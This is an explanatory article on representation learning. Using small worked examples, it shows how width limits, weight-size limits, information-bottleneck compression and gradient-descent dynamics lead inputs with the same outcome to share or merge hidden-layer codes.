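# Representation Sharing Under Capacity Limits: Why Inputs with the Same Outcome Come to Share a Hidden-Layer Code

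## What are hidden-layer codes and capacity limits?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. It consists of layers of units, and each unit holds a number. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how the numbers in one layer produce those in the next. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the output. The list of numbers that an input produces in a hidden layer is its code, or representation.

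Inputs that lead to the same outcome often have nearly the same hidden-layer code. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs may produce almost identical activity in its last hidden layer for photographs of two very different cats. A common explanation is that the layer has limited capacity, and encoding a distinction that doesn't affect the answer wastes some of it. Whether that explanation holds depends a good deal on what "capacity" means, and a network small enough to work out by hand shows why.

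### From input to code to output

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use about the simplest network with a hidden layer. An input vector x identifies an item, such as a canary. A table of weights W₁ turns x into the code h = W₁x in the middle layer, which is called "hidden" because it corresponds to neither the input nor the output. A second table W₂, the readout, turns the code into a prediction ŷ = W₂h of the item's properties, such as whether it can fly or move. The network is linear, meaning that each unit only adds up its weighted inputs.

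Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are wrong. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repairs them bit by bit. After each example it compares the prediction with the correct output y and moves every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the squared error fastest. Writing e = y − ŷ for the error and λ for a small step size, the two changes are:

- change in W₂ = λ e hᵀ
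- change in W₁ = λ W₂ᵀ e xᵀ

(The raised T swaps rows and columns.) A readout weight changes by the error at its output times the activity of its hidden unit. An input weight changes by the error carried back to its hidden unit through the readout weights, times the activity of its input. The second calculation is backpropagation, and networks with many layers repeat it layer by layer.

### Four inputs and two outcomes

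Now take four inputs, A, B, C and D. A and B lead to outcome X, while C and D lead to outcome Y. Each input is one-hot: A is (1,0,0,0), B is (0,1,0,0), and so on. The correct outputs are the columns of this table:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All pairs of one-hot inputs are equally similar, so any systematic similarity between the codes of A and B must come from their outcomes. One-hot inputs also make the codes easy to find, because the code of A is the first column of W₁, the code of B is the second, and so on. The network has no biases, which are constants that some networks add to each unit.

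Suppose that before a training step on A, a network with two hidden units gives A the code (0.5, 0.2), and the readout copies each hidden unit to the matching output. The prediction is therefore also (0.5, 0.2). The target is (1, 0), so the error is (0.5, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, A's code becomes (0.55, 0.18), the readout shifts slightly, and the new prediction is about (0.57, 0.17). The step changed only A's column of W₁, because the other three inputs were zero, but it also changed W₂, which B, C and D all use.

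A and B are co-predicting inputs, meaning that they lead to the same outcome. They never appear together, since the network sees one input at a time. Co-occurring inputs, by contrast, do appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress and then restore the set of common words in a stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often turn up in the same stretch, and the network gave them related directions, so that the presence of one helped to restore the other. "Sofa" and "couch" are closer to A and B, because a writer usually picks one of them and much the same text follows either way. Many word pairs are both co-predicting and co-occurring, so it is hard to tell from ordinary text which relation produced a similar code.

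### How many hidden units the task needs

With one hidden unit, an exact fit is impossible because every output is a multiple of one fixed vector, and (1,0) and (0,1) are not multiples of the same vector.

With two hidden units, the readout is a 2×2 matrix. To fit the data exactly, it has to produce both (1,0) and (0,1), which are linearly independent, so it must be invertible. This means each output comes from exactly one code. A and B have the same output, so they must have the same code whatever the weights, and the same is true of C and D.

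Two hidden units can represent four distinct codes, such as the corners of a square, (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). But they cannot give A and B different codes if a linear readout must produce exactly the same numbers for both. If the task only required the larger of the two outputs to be the correct one, as in many classifiers, A and B could keep slightly different codes without reducing accuracy. Whether A and B must share a code therefore depends as much on the readout and the requirement of an exact fit as on the width of the hidden layer.

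With a third hidden unit, inputs with the same outcome no longer have to share a code. The readout now has two rows and three columns, so it always maps some direction in the hidden layer to zero. Suppose it copies units 1 and 2 to the outputs and gives unit 3 no weight. Then A can have the code (1,0,1), B (1,0,−1), C (0,1,1) and D (0,1,−1). All four codes differ, and all four outputs are exactly right. A second readout attached to the same layer could use unit 3 to distinguish A from B, so identical outputs don't prove that two codes have merged.

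In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of exact fits for two-layer linear networks and found that, with enough hidden units, the hidden-layer codes can take almost any arrangement. They also took a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units, trained to recognise handwritten digits, and changed its hidden activity for 1,024 training images so that the codes together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

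One reason a network with spare units might merge A and B is that doing so can reduce the total size of its weights. In the three-unit example, the squares of all the weights add up to 10, with 8 from the four codes and 2 from the readout. Setting unit 3 to zero for every input lowers the total to 6 without changing the outputs. Shrinking the remaining code entries to about 0.84 and raising the readout weights to about 1.19 lowers it to 5.66, the minimum for any exact fit.

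In any exact fit, removing any part of a code that lies along directions the readout multiplies by zero leaves the outputs unchanged and lowers the sum of squares. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squares therefore has nothing along those directions, and the codes for A and B coincide, whether the layer has three units or three thousand. Keeping them a distance d apart would add at least d²/2 to the sum.

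Braun and colleagues give the formula H = R√S VᵀX for the codes in the smallest-weight fit to any such task. The columns of X are the inputs, and the columns of H are their codes. V and S come from the singular value decomposition of the best linear map from inputs to outputs, which splits the map into independent directions, each with a strength. In the four-input example, V contains two directions, "A or B" and "C or D", each with strength √2. R is an arbitrary rotation or reflection, so individual units may look quite different from one trained network to another, but the distances between codes are the same in all of them.

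Small weights can also make a network more robust to noise in its weights. If random noise is added to every weight, readout weights that should be zero no longer are, so a difference between A and B along unit 3 affects the output. Braun and colleagues proved that the fits most robust to this noise are those with the smallest codes and readout weights. With one-hot inputs, these are the fits with the smallest weights overall. Requiring robustness to noise in the inputs instead leaves the codes almost unconstrained.

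Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the smallest-weight fit. Saxe and colleagues showed that it comes close when the initial weights are small. Networks that started from large random weights learned the same outputs but kept different, partly arbitrary similarities between their codes.

### Width, bits and weight size

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists seven quantities called "capacity" in this literature. The four-input example needs only width, bits and weight size.

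Width is the number of units in a layer. In a linear network, it limits the rank of the map from inputs to outputs, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can vary. The example needs rank 2, so it needs two units. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) gave an early reason to doubt that width is what limits the capacity of trained networks. On a standard set of handwritten digits, 32 hidden units were enough to bring the training error to zero. Adding more units kept lowering the error on new images, whereas if width were the limit, the larger networks should have overfitted, memorising quirks of the training images and doing worse on new ones.

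One suggestion is that training favours small weights, and that weight size is the capacity that matters. In a linear network, a limit on the sum of squared weights restricts the strengths of the directions in the map, whereas a limit on width restricts their number. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) shows that a limit on the sum of squared weights can also restrict nonlinear networks. In networks of rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero, it bounds what a network of any fixed depth can fit, even when the width is unlimited.

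Bits measure how much a code reveals about the input. If A, B, C and D are equally likely, identifying the input takes 2 bits and identifying the outcome takes 1. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) describes the information bottleneck as a trade-off between compressing the input and keeping what predicts the target. In this example, compression would discard the extra bit, which only distinguishes inputs with the same outcome.

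A layer's width does not limit how many bits it can carry if its units take real values with unlimited precision. A single unit that equals 1 for A, 1.01 for B, 2 for C and 2.01 for D carries the full 2 bits, even though no linear readout from one unit can fit the task. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) explains that, for many common kinds of unit and almost every setting of the weights, a noiseless network retains everything about its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activity, even where later layers are narrower. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that this information is infinite when the input and the network's output both vary continuously.

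This also applies to the two-unit network. An exact fit gives A and B the same code, but a fit that is off by a millionth can leave their codes about a millionth apart, and a later layer with perfect precision could magnify the gap. Only noise or rounding limits the number of bits the code can carry. Rounding the single unit above to one decimal place gives 1.0 for both A and B and 2.0 for both C and D, which leaves only the bit that predicts the outcome.

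Real computers round numbers, so the amount of information a vector can hold is limited and can be calculated. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) note that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each can hold at most 32,768 bits, or about 1,931 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 128,256. They kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen passage. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. In a smaller related model, whose input vectors have 2,048 numbers, the vector supplied about 2,120 bits of the information needed to reproduce passages from books, around 6% of the 32,768-bit limit.

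How much a hidden-layer code can hold depends largely on the network that reads it. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) lengthened the passage one token at a time and required perfect reproduction, reaching an average of 1,438 tokens with the same 8-billion-weight model. When they cut pretrained models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them, the number of tokens they could recover from one vector rose with both the number of layers kept and the width. However, a network cannot always use the information it can recover. Placing one of these vectors before a test question lowered the model's accuracy, even when the original passage was still in view.

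Bits can also measure how much a network's weights store, which is separate from the number of bits in a code. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so every correct prediction must come from memory. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so here, too, the nominal number of bits is a poor guide to how many a trained network uses.

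A bottleneck is a layer with too little capacity to keep every input distinct. The two-unit layer is therefore a bottleneck if its units have low enough precision, but not if their precision is unlimited.

### Sharing, merging and superposition

Picture the hidden layer as a sheet of paper, with each code as an arrow from one corner.

Sharing means that two codes use overlapping directions or weights. For example, the code for A might be an arrow that points mostly right and slightly up, and the code for B an arrow that points mostly right and slightly down. The arrows have a large rightward component in common but are still distinct.

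In merging, the two arrows end at the same point, or too close together for later layers to separate them. From the endpoint alone, one can tell that the input was A or B, but not which. The two-unit network with an exact fit merges A and B.

Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions, while still allowing a suitable readout to recover each one. Features are properties of the input that a network represents, usually as directions in a layer. In a layer with only one dimension, for example, the code is a point on a line. One feature pushes the point right and another pushes it left. If the two are rarely present together, a point at 0.7 on the right almost always means that the first feature has the value 0.7 and the second is absent. According to Shi and colleagues, a readout with rectified linear units recovers both features almost perfectly as they become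 rarer, while any linear readout loses at least half the variation in each.

Limited capacity can cause both merging, which discards a distinction between inputs, and superposition, which preserves it. A unit that responds to several features is not evidence of either, because such units also appear when each feature has its own fully separate direction and those directions are rotated relative to the units.

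### Two claims to test

In the example, limiting width forces inputs with the same outcome to share a code only when the network has exactly two hidden units, an exact fit and a linear readout. Limiting weight size merges their codes at any width of two or more, provided that training actually reaches small weights. This may also happen in nonlinear networks. *When Representations Align* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) presents a theory of large, flexible networks in which two inputs with the same target end up with the same code if training starts from very small weights. A fair test of whether capacity limits cause merging therefore has to vary one kind of capacity, keep the task and data fixed, and measure the distance between the codes of inputs with the same outcome. Finding merged codes in a small network is not enough, since the codes might have merged in a large one too.

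The other claim is that when two items share a code, revising one disturbs the other. Suppose that A now leads to Y, and the network trains on A alone. B's outcome hasn't changed, but B shares A's code, so any change to the readout that moves the prediction for A moves the prediction for B equally. Saxe and colleagues analyzed a case in which a network learns a new fact about one item (a pine has some new property) instead of revising an old one, and changes only the readout weights for that property. The prediction then carries over to any other item in proportion to the overlap between the two codes, from fully if they are identical to not at all if they are perpendicular.

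However, gradient descent can also change A's own input weights, which doesn't affect B. How much the prediction for B worsens depends on how the correction is divided between the two sets of weights. To show that merging causes this, an experiment must compare networks that made the same predictions before the revision but differed in how close the codes of A and B were.

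## Which inputs can share a code without losing predictions?

With two hidden units and an exact fit, A and B had to merge because the readout left no alternative. A limit in bits only caps how much a code can reveal about the input, so many different merges would satisfy it. Some of those merges leave predictions intact, while others make prediction impossible, and information theory measures how much predictive information each one loses.

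### Measuring what a code keeps

The entropy of the input, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to identify the input, which is 2 for four equally likely inputs. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the average uncertainty about the outcome Y that remains after learning the code Z. The mutual information I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning the code, and it is zero when the two are independent.

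Two of these quantities matter for a code: I(X;Z), the bits it carries about the input, and I(Z;Y), the bits it carries about the outcome. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) bounds I(X;Z) by the entropy of the code, H(Z), which is at most log₂ of the number of different codes. If each input always produces the same code, I(X;Z) equals H(Z). By the data processing inequality, a code that depends only on the input can't carry more information about the outcome than the input does.

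Take A, B, C and D again, equally likely, with A and B leading to X and C and D to Y. (From here on, X in a formula stands for the input and Y for the outcome.) Different merges keep different amounts of information about the outcome:

| Inputs that share a code | Bits about the input | Bits about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| A with B | 1.5 | 1 |
| A with B, and C with D | 1 | 1 |
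| A with C | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| A with C, and B with D | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |

Merging A with B and C with D cuts the code from 2 bits to 1 and keeps the full bit of information about the outcome. Merging A with C and B with D also leaves a 1-bit code, but it carries no information about the outcome because each merged pair contains one input with each outcome. Merging only A with C loses half a bit of information about the outcome. The code still determines the outcome when the input is B or D, but when it is A or C, which happens half the time, both outcomes are equally likely.

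### The price of a merge

The same calculation works for any two codes. Let codes i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the probabilities of the various outcomes under each. The merged code has probability pᵢ + pⱼ. Its outcome distribution M is the average of Pᵢ and Pⱼ, weighted by πᵢ = pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ) and πⱼ = pⱼ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). Slonim and Tishby, in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*, give the predictive information lost:

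- loss = (pᵢ + pⱼ) × JS(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)
- JS(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) = H(M) − πᵢH(Pᵢ) − πⱼH(Pⱼ)

JS is the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The formula follows from the definition of mutual information. A merge leaves H(Y) and every other code unchanged. It only raises the uncertainty in these two cases from the average of their separate entropies to the entropy of the mixture.

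Mixing two different distributions gives an entropy above the average of their entropies, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Pᵢ and Pⱼ match. A and C have a combined probability of 1/2, and their mixture is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, so the loss is half a bit. A and B always lead to the same outcome, so the loss is zero.

The number of bits that a merge saves has a similar formula, (pᵢ + pⱼ) × H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the two weights. This formula doesn't depend on the outcomes, so among equally common inputs, every merge saves the same number of bits, and merging the pair with the most similar outcome distributions loses the least predictive information. If the distributions are identical, the merge loses none. This is the information-theoretic case for merging co-predicting inputs first.

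The loss per bit saved, JS/H(π), always lies between 0 and 1. When every input has one certain outcome, as in the example, this ratio is 0 for inputs with the same outcome and 1 for inputs with different outcomes.

When outcomes are uncertain, two inputs have "the same outcome" only if every outcome is equally probable under both, so sharing a most likely outcome isn't enough. Suppose one input leads to X with probability 0.9 and an equally common input leads to X with probability 0.6. Merging them doesn't reduce accuracy, because X is the best single guess for both. But the best prediction for the merged pair is X with probability 0.75, so merging loses about 0.09 bits of information about the outcome for each bit saved in the code.

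Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives an example of a merge with a larger loss. Two equally likely contexts have next-token probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9. If they share a code, the best available prediction is 0.5/0.5, which adds about 0.53 bits of loss. No readout can recover those bits, because the code no longer distinguishes the contexts. If the trained readout outputs 0.6/0.4 instead, it adds about another 0.03 bits, which further training of the readout could remove. Poor predictions for two inputs are therefore not enough to show that a network has merged them, since the readout may be the cause.

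### Minimal sufficient codes

A code Z is sufficient if it carries all the information that the input X carries about the outcome Y, so that I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The uncompressed input is always sufficient. A minimal sufficient code keeps the fewest bits about the input of any sufficient code.

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, construct the smallest code that preserves all predictive information by grouping two inputs if and only if each outcome has the same probability given either input. Splitting a group adds bits without improving any prediction, and merging two groups loses predictive information. Shalizi and Crutchfield maximize prediction first and compress second, because compressing first would give every input the same code.

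The rule also applies to sequences, with histories as the inputs and everything that follows as the outcome. Each group of histories that can share a code is then a predictive state. In an example adapted from Chedid, someone picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. After two heads and one tail, in any order, the chance that the next toss is heads is 0.68. The prediction depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails. For three tosses, replacing the full sequence with this difference reduces the code from about 2.76 bits to 2.00 without losing any information about future tosses.

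Tegmark and Wu (2019) prove in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* that the probabilities of each class given an input keep all the information the input has about its class. With n classes, this takes n − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. A photograph of a cat or a dog can therefore be reduced to one number, the probability that it shows a cat. All photographs with a probability of 0.8 could share a code, whatever the animals look like.

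A code can be sufficient without being minimal, and the reverse is also possible. A network that copies its entire input to the hidden layer has a sufficient code that is far from minimal, while one that gives every input the same code has a minimal code that is not sufficient. *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (Huang, 2026) makes a similar distinction for models that predict sequences. Compression promotes minimality, while a test for sufficiency checks whether older history still improves the predictions.

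In practice, two inputs rarely have exactly the same outcome distribution. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics. For a finite set of inputs and a given outcome, the grouping rule always produces one, but it may still give every input its own code. Even "sofa" and "couch" probably don't give exactly the same probabilities for every continuation, so the rule, applied strictly, would separate them and nearly every other pair of words.

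### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck allows merges that are cheap but not free. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, proposed choosing the code that minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term penalises bits about the input, and the second rewards bits about the outcome. β sets the weight on the second term. At β = 0 the best choice is one code for every input, and as β grows the best code becomes more detailed.

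Earlier theories of lossy compression required someone to specify in advance how bad each error was. For speech, that would mean knowing which parts of the sound wave matter. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the recording, but the recording alone doesn't show that the words are the part worth keeping. Tishby and colleagues defined the relevant information in a signal as the information it provides about a second variable, such as the transcript.

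Codes in this framework can be random, so that one input sometimes gets one code and sometimes another. Tishby and colleagues showed that in the best solution, the probability that input x gets code z is proportional to

p(z) × 2^(−βD)

Here p(z) is the overall probability of code z. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra error, in bits, from predicting x's outcome with z's outcome distribution instead of x's own. This measure of error follows from the objective, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately.

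The formula depends on the input x only through its outcome distribution, so two inputs with identical distributions must have the same chance of getting each code, for every positive β. A direct argument gives the same result. If A and B were assigned codes in different proportions, giving both the average proportions would reduce the information the code carries about the input without changing the relation between code and outcome.

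Shalizi and Crutchfield describe β as an exchange rate, at which the method gives up 1/β bits of prediction to save one bit of code. In the four-input example, where lower scores are better, keeping all four codes separate scores 2 − β, merging the co-predicting pairs scores 1 − β, and using a single code scores 0. The paired code is therefore best when β is above 1, and the single code is best when β is below 1. Merging only A with C scores 1.5 − 0.5β, which is worse than the paired code at any β.

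As β grows without limit, the best code approaches the minimal sufficient one. This code leaves out any detail that does not help predict the outcome, even though Tishby and colleagues describe the code in this limit as "arbitrarily detailed".

### Inputs with similar outcomes

Inputs whose outcomes are similar but not identical merge only if the budget is tight enough. *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning* (2020) describes how the best code changes abruptly as β passes certain critical values. According to *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023), two codes can merge or split only when 1/β is an eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the outcome distributions of the inputs sharing a code.

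The critical value of β can differ widely between pairs of inputs, as two pairs from above show. If two equally likely inputs have outcome probabilities of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, the best codes for them start to differ once β passes about 1.6. For 0.9/0.1 and 0.6/0.4, this happens at about 8. The codes separate gradually at first, with each input only somewhat more likely to get one code than the other. Fully separate codes don't beat a fully merged one until β is about 1.9 for the first pair and 11 for the second.

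Tegmark and Wu proved that, with two possible outcomes, the best non-random codes of limited entropy divide the inputs into neighbouring ranges of probability. For example, one code might cover every photograph whose probability of showing a cat is below 0.2, the next those between 0.2 and 0.6, and so on.

The proof swaps photographs between codes. Suppose one code covers photographs with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, while another covers photographs with probability 0.5. Exchanging some of the 0.9s for equally common 0.5s leaves both codes as common as before, so the entropy stays the same. But the codes' average probabilities move apart, so the codes carry more information about the animal. Any code with a gap in its range can be improved this way. A tighter budget leads to fewer and wider ranges.

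Slonim and Tishby measured how much information about the outcome is lost when inputs in real data are merged. Their inputs were words and other strings of characters from online discussion groups, and the outcome was the group in which a string appeared. Their algorithm started with a separate code for every string and repeatedly merged the two codes whose merger lost the least information about the group. With two groups, one on atheism and one on religion, it lost about 0.1% of this information when it reduced 5,765 strings to 50 codes, and about 10% when it reduced them to six.

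With 20 groups to tell apart, merging lost more information. Reducing 5,148 strings to 50 codes kept only about 70% of the information. At each step, the algorithm makes the merge that loses the least, which doesn't guarantee the best final set of codes, so a better method might have kept more. Even so, the comparison fits the merging formula. Two strings that are each equally common in two groups can still differ across 20, so an outcome with more possible values leaves fewer pairs that can merge with little loss.

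### Several tasks behind one code

A code often has to serve more than one task. If a second task labels A and C as 1 and B and D as 0, no two inputs agree on both labels, so merging any two loses predictions for at least one task. If the code can hold only 1 bit, merging A with B and C with D preserves all predictions for the first task and none for the second. Merging A with C and B with D, which was useless for the first task alone, does the opposite.

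Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a general limit for this situation. Let Y₁ to Y_T be the labels for T tasks, and let the shared code carry at most C bits about the input. The capacity-redundancy inequality is

I(Z;Y₁) + … + I(Z;Y_T) ≤ C + TC

TC is the total correlation of the labels, which is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the labels are independent and grows as they become more redundant.

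The sum on the left equals the information the code carries about all the labels jointly, plus TC, minus the total correlation that remains among the labels given the code. The joint information can't exceed C, because the code depends on the labels only through the input. The remaining total correlation can't be negative, so dropping it gives the inequality.

If a 3-bit code has to predict five independent 1-bit labels, TC is zero, so the information it keeps about each label adds up to at most 3 bits, an average of 0.6 bits per label. One way to reach this limit is to keep three labels perfectly and drop the other two. The limit applies only to the total, so it doesn't determine which tasks lose information or whether the loss is spread across all of them. Keeping b bits for each of T independent tasks takes at least T × b bits of capacity, so keeping all five labels perfectly takes 5 bits.

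If the five labels are identical, their separate entropies still add up to 5 bits but their joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is 4 bits. A 1-bit code can then supply 1 + 4 = 5 bits in total, one for each task, because the same bit determines all five labels.

The inequality can also be loose. With five identical labels and a 3-bit code, it allows a total of 7 bits across the labels, but the total can't exceed 5. A positive total correlation (TC) also doesn't guarantee that one label helps predict another. Take two independent fair coin flips and a third label that records whether they differ. Their TC is 1 bit, yet no single label gives any information about either of the others. A 1-bit code that copies one label carries no information about the other two, so its total is 1 bit, while the inequality allows 2. Khan, who also tested the idea by fine-tuning a language model, acknowledges that the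 inequality doesn't capture information that tasks provide only in combination.

The problem is especially severe for language models, because the text that follows a passage can depend on almost anything in it. Two passages may be followed by the same word and still need different codes if the difference between them affects the text a few sentences later.

### Best codes and trained networks

All of these results describe the best code under a budget, but they don't show that a trained network ends up with such a code. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, found problems even with the idea that the best code is useful.

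They studied tasks in which every input has one certain label, as in most image classification. When the code has fewer bits than it needs to identify the label, each bit can carry at most one bit about the label, and a very crude code reaches this limit. In the four-input example with a budget of half a bit, the code could either record the correct outcome or stay blank, chosen at random with equal probability. It would carry half a bit about the input and half a bit about the outcome, which is the best possible, but it wouldn't group inputs in any interesting way.

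When labels are certain, a tight budget also gives no reason to merge similar classes first. Any two classes then have completely different outcome distributions. If the classes are equally common, the merging formula therefore gives the same loss for merging border collies with golden retrievers as for merging them with teapots, even though the dogs look alike. A preference for merging the dogs would have to come from uncertain labels, additional tasks, or the way the network learns.

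Kolchinsky and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a network with a noisy hidden layer of two units and penalized the square of the information the layer carried about the image. As they increased the penalty, the codes went from ten clusters, one per digit, to six, then three, then one. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight shared the third. The digits were grouped differently in other runs with the same penalty.

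Without the penalty, the same network classified its training images almost perfectly, but the codes for each digit stayed spread out. The layer carried about 11.5 bits about the image, although 3.3 bits are enough to identify one of ten equally common digits. It could carry this much through two noisy units because the network could make its activity large compared with the noise. Standard training rewards correct predictions and doesn't penalize extra bits, so the network can use any code that keeps the information needed to predict the digit, whether or not that code merges inputs. If a network trained this way merges inputs anyway, something other than a limit on bits must be the cause.

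## How does gradient descent bring two codes together?

Gradient descent can merge the codes of two inputs even when the layer has room to keep them apart and the training objective doesn't penalise extra bits or large weights.

Suppose the network with two hidden units has a readout that copies each unit to the matching output. A already has the code (1, 0), so its prediction is exactly right, while B has the code (0.6, 0.3). B's error is (0.4, −0.3), and the learning rule moves B's code in the direction of this error, straight towards A's code. A step of size 0.1 takes B's code to (0.64, 0.27) and cuts the distance between the codes from 0.5 to 0.45. B's code moves towards A's because the readout already gives the right answer there, although the calculation doesn't use A's code.

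According to van Rossem and Saxe, much the same happens in any network with a continuous readout, which gives nearby codes similar predictions. Training can correct the prediction for B by changing the readout's output at B's code or by moving B's code towards A's. If the codes are far apart, a flexible readout can change its output at one without affecting the other, so the codes can stay where they are. If they are close, changing the output at one also changes it at the other, and moving the codes becomes a fast way to reduce the error.

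With only two hidden units, an exact fit would force A and B to merge, as the width calculation showed. A third unit makes the outcome less certain. If the readout gives that unit no weight, B's error doesn't change B's activity there, so any difference between A and B on that unit stays. If the readout gives it some weight, the difference causes an error, and training can then remove either the difference or the weight.

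### A theory of two codes

Van Rossem and Saxe's 2024 theory predicts which of the two disappears. It splits a network at one hidden layer into an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input x into a code h, and the decoder, which is the readout and may have many layers, turns the code into a prediction ŷ. Both can be any smooth functions. A smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so for two inputs with similar codes the theory replaces each function with a linear approximation around the midpoint. It then applies gradient descent directly to these approximations, as if the network could adjust them freely.

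If the codes only move towards or away from each other, three quantities describe the training:

- c, the squared distance between the two codes
- p, the squared distance between the two predictions
- w = p − (ŷ₂ − ŷ₁)·(y₂ − y₁), which is zero when the predictions differ by exactly as much as the targets y₁ and y₂

Let d be the squared distance between the inputs. The first two quantities change at these rates:

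- rate of change of c = −(d/τ_h) w
- rate of change of p = −(c/τ_y + dp/(τ_h c)) w

A third equation describes w. The constants 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y are the effective learning rates of the encoder and the readout. The architecture affects the theory only through these two constants, which van Rossem and Saxe estimated by fitting the equations to trained networks.

When the targets are the same, w equals p, so the codes keep approaching each other as long as the predictions differ. The predictions can become equal either because the codes have met or because the readout has become flat between them.

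The ratio p/c is the squared steepness of the readout along the line that joins the codes. Multiplying it by dτ_y/τ_h gives a scaled steepness, s. The two equations imply that c and s always rise or fall by the same amount. If the targets agree, both fall, and training stops when the smaller one reaches zero. Suppose that c, the squared distance between the codes, starts at 0.3 and s at 0.5. Then c reaches zero first, so the codes merge. If c instead starts at 0.5 and s at 0.3, the readout becomes flat while c is still 0.2, and the codes stay apart.

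For any pair of targets, the final squared distance is

A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²)

where

- A_high = c − s, measured at the start of training
- A_low = √(τ_y/τ_h) × |x₂ − x₁| × |y₂ − y₁|

A_high depends on the random starting weights. A_low depends on the data and is zero when the targets agree. The formula follows from two facts. The difference c − s never changes, and when the predictions are right, the product cs equals A_low². Solving for c gives the formula. Here are three cases:

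| A_high | A_low | Starting c and s | Final c | Final s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The first two pairs start the same way, but only the pair with matching targets merges. In the third case, the codes stay distinct even though the targets match. In the first case, the squared distance between the codes shrinks exponentially late in training, at a rate proportional to the size of A_high, so any finite amount of training leaves a small gap.

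The formula makes the strong assumption that codes move only along the line between them. Suppose a network with three hidden units gives A the code (1, 0, 0.25) and B the code (1, 0, −0.25), while C and D both have (0, 1, 0). The readout copies units 1 and 2 to the outputs and adds half of unit 3 to output X. With equal learning rates for both sets of weights, c is 0.25 and s is 0.5, so the formula predicts a merger. But gradient descent also changes A and B along unit 1, which makes their predictions match much sooner. The codes start 0.5 apart and finish about 0.45 apart.

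If the starting weights are small, the difference that remains between the codes for A and B is too small to matter for most practical purposes. In this kind of linear network, with one-hot inputs and small steps, training on A and B equally often never widens the gap between their codes. If they start 0.01 apart, they finish at most 0.01 apart. Inputs with different outcomes must have different codes for the network to fit the data, and in the smallest-weight fit those codes are about 1.2 apart.

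### Rich and lazy learning

The size of the starting weights determines whether A_low or A_high dominates the formula. For example, suppose two pairs of inputs start with the same c and s, but one pair has matching targets and the other has different targets and an A_low of 0.3. If c starts at 0.005 and s at 0.003, the matching pair finishes at a squared distance of 0.002 and the other pair at 0.30, 150 times as large. If both starting values are a thousand times larger, the pairs finish at 2 and 2.04. The network fits the targets in both cases, but with the larger starting values it is almost impossible to tell from the distances between codes which inputs share an outcome.

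Researchers call these two kinds of training rich, where the task reshapes the codes, and lazy, where the codes stay close to their random starting arrangement and the network fits the data mainly by adjusting how it maps them to outputs. The second pair of numbers illustrates only the direction of the effect, because the linear approximation becomes unreliable when codes start far apart.

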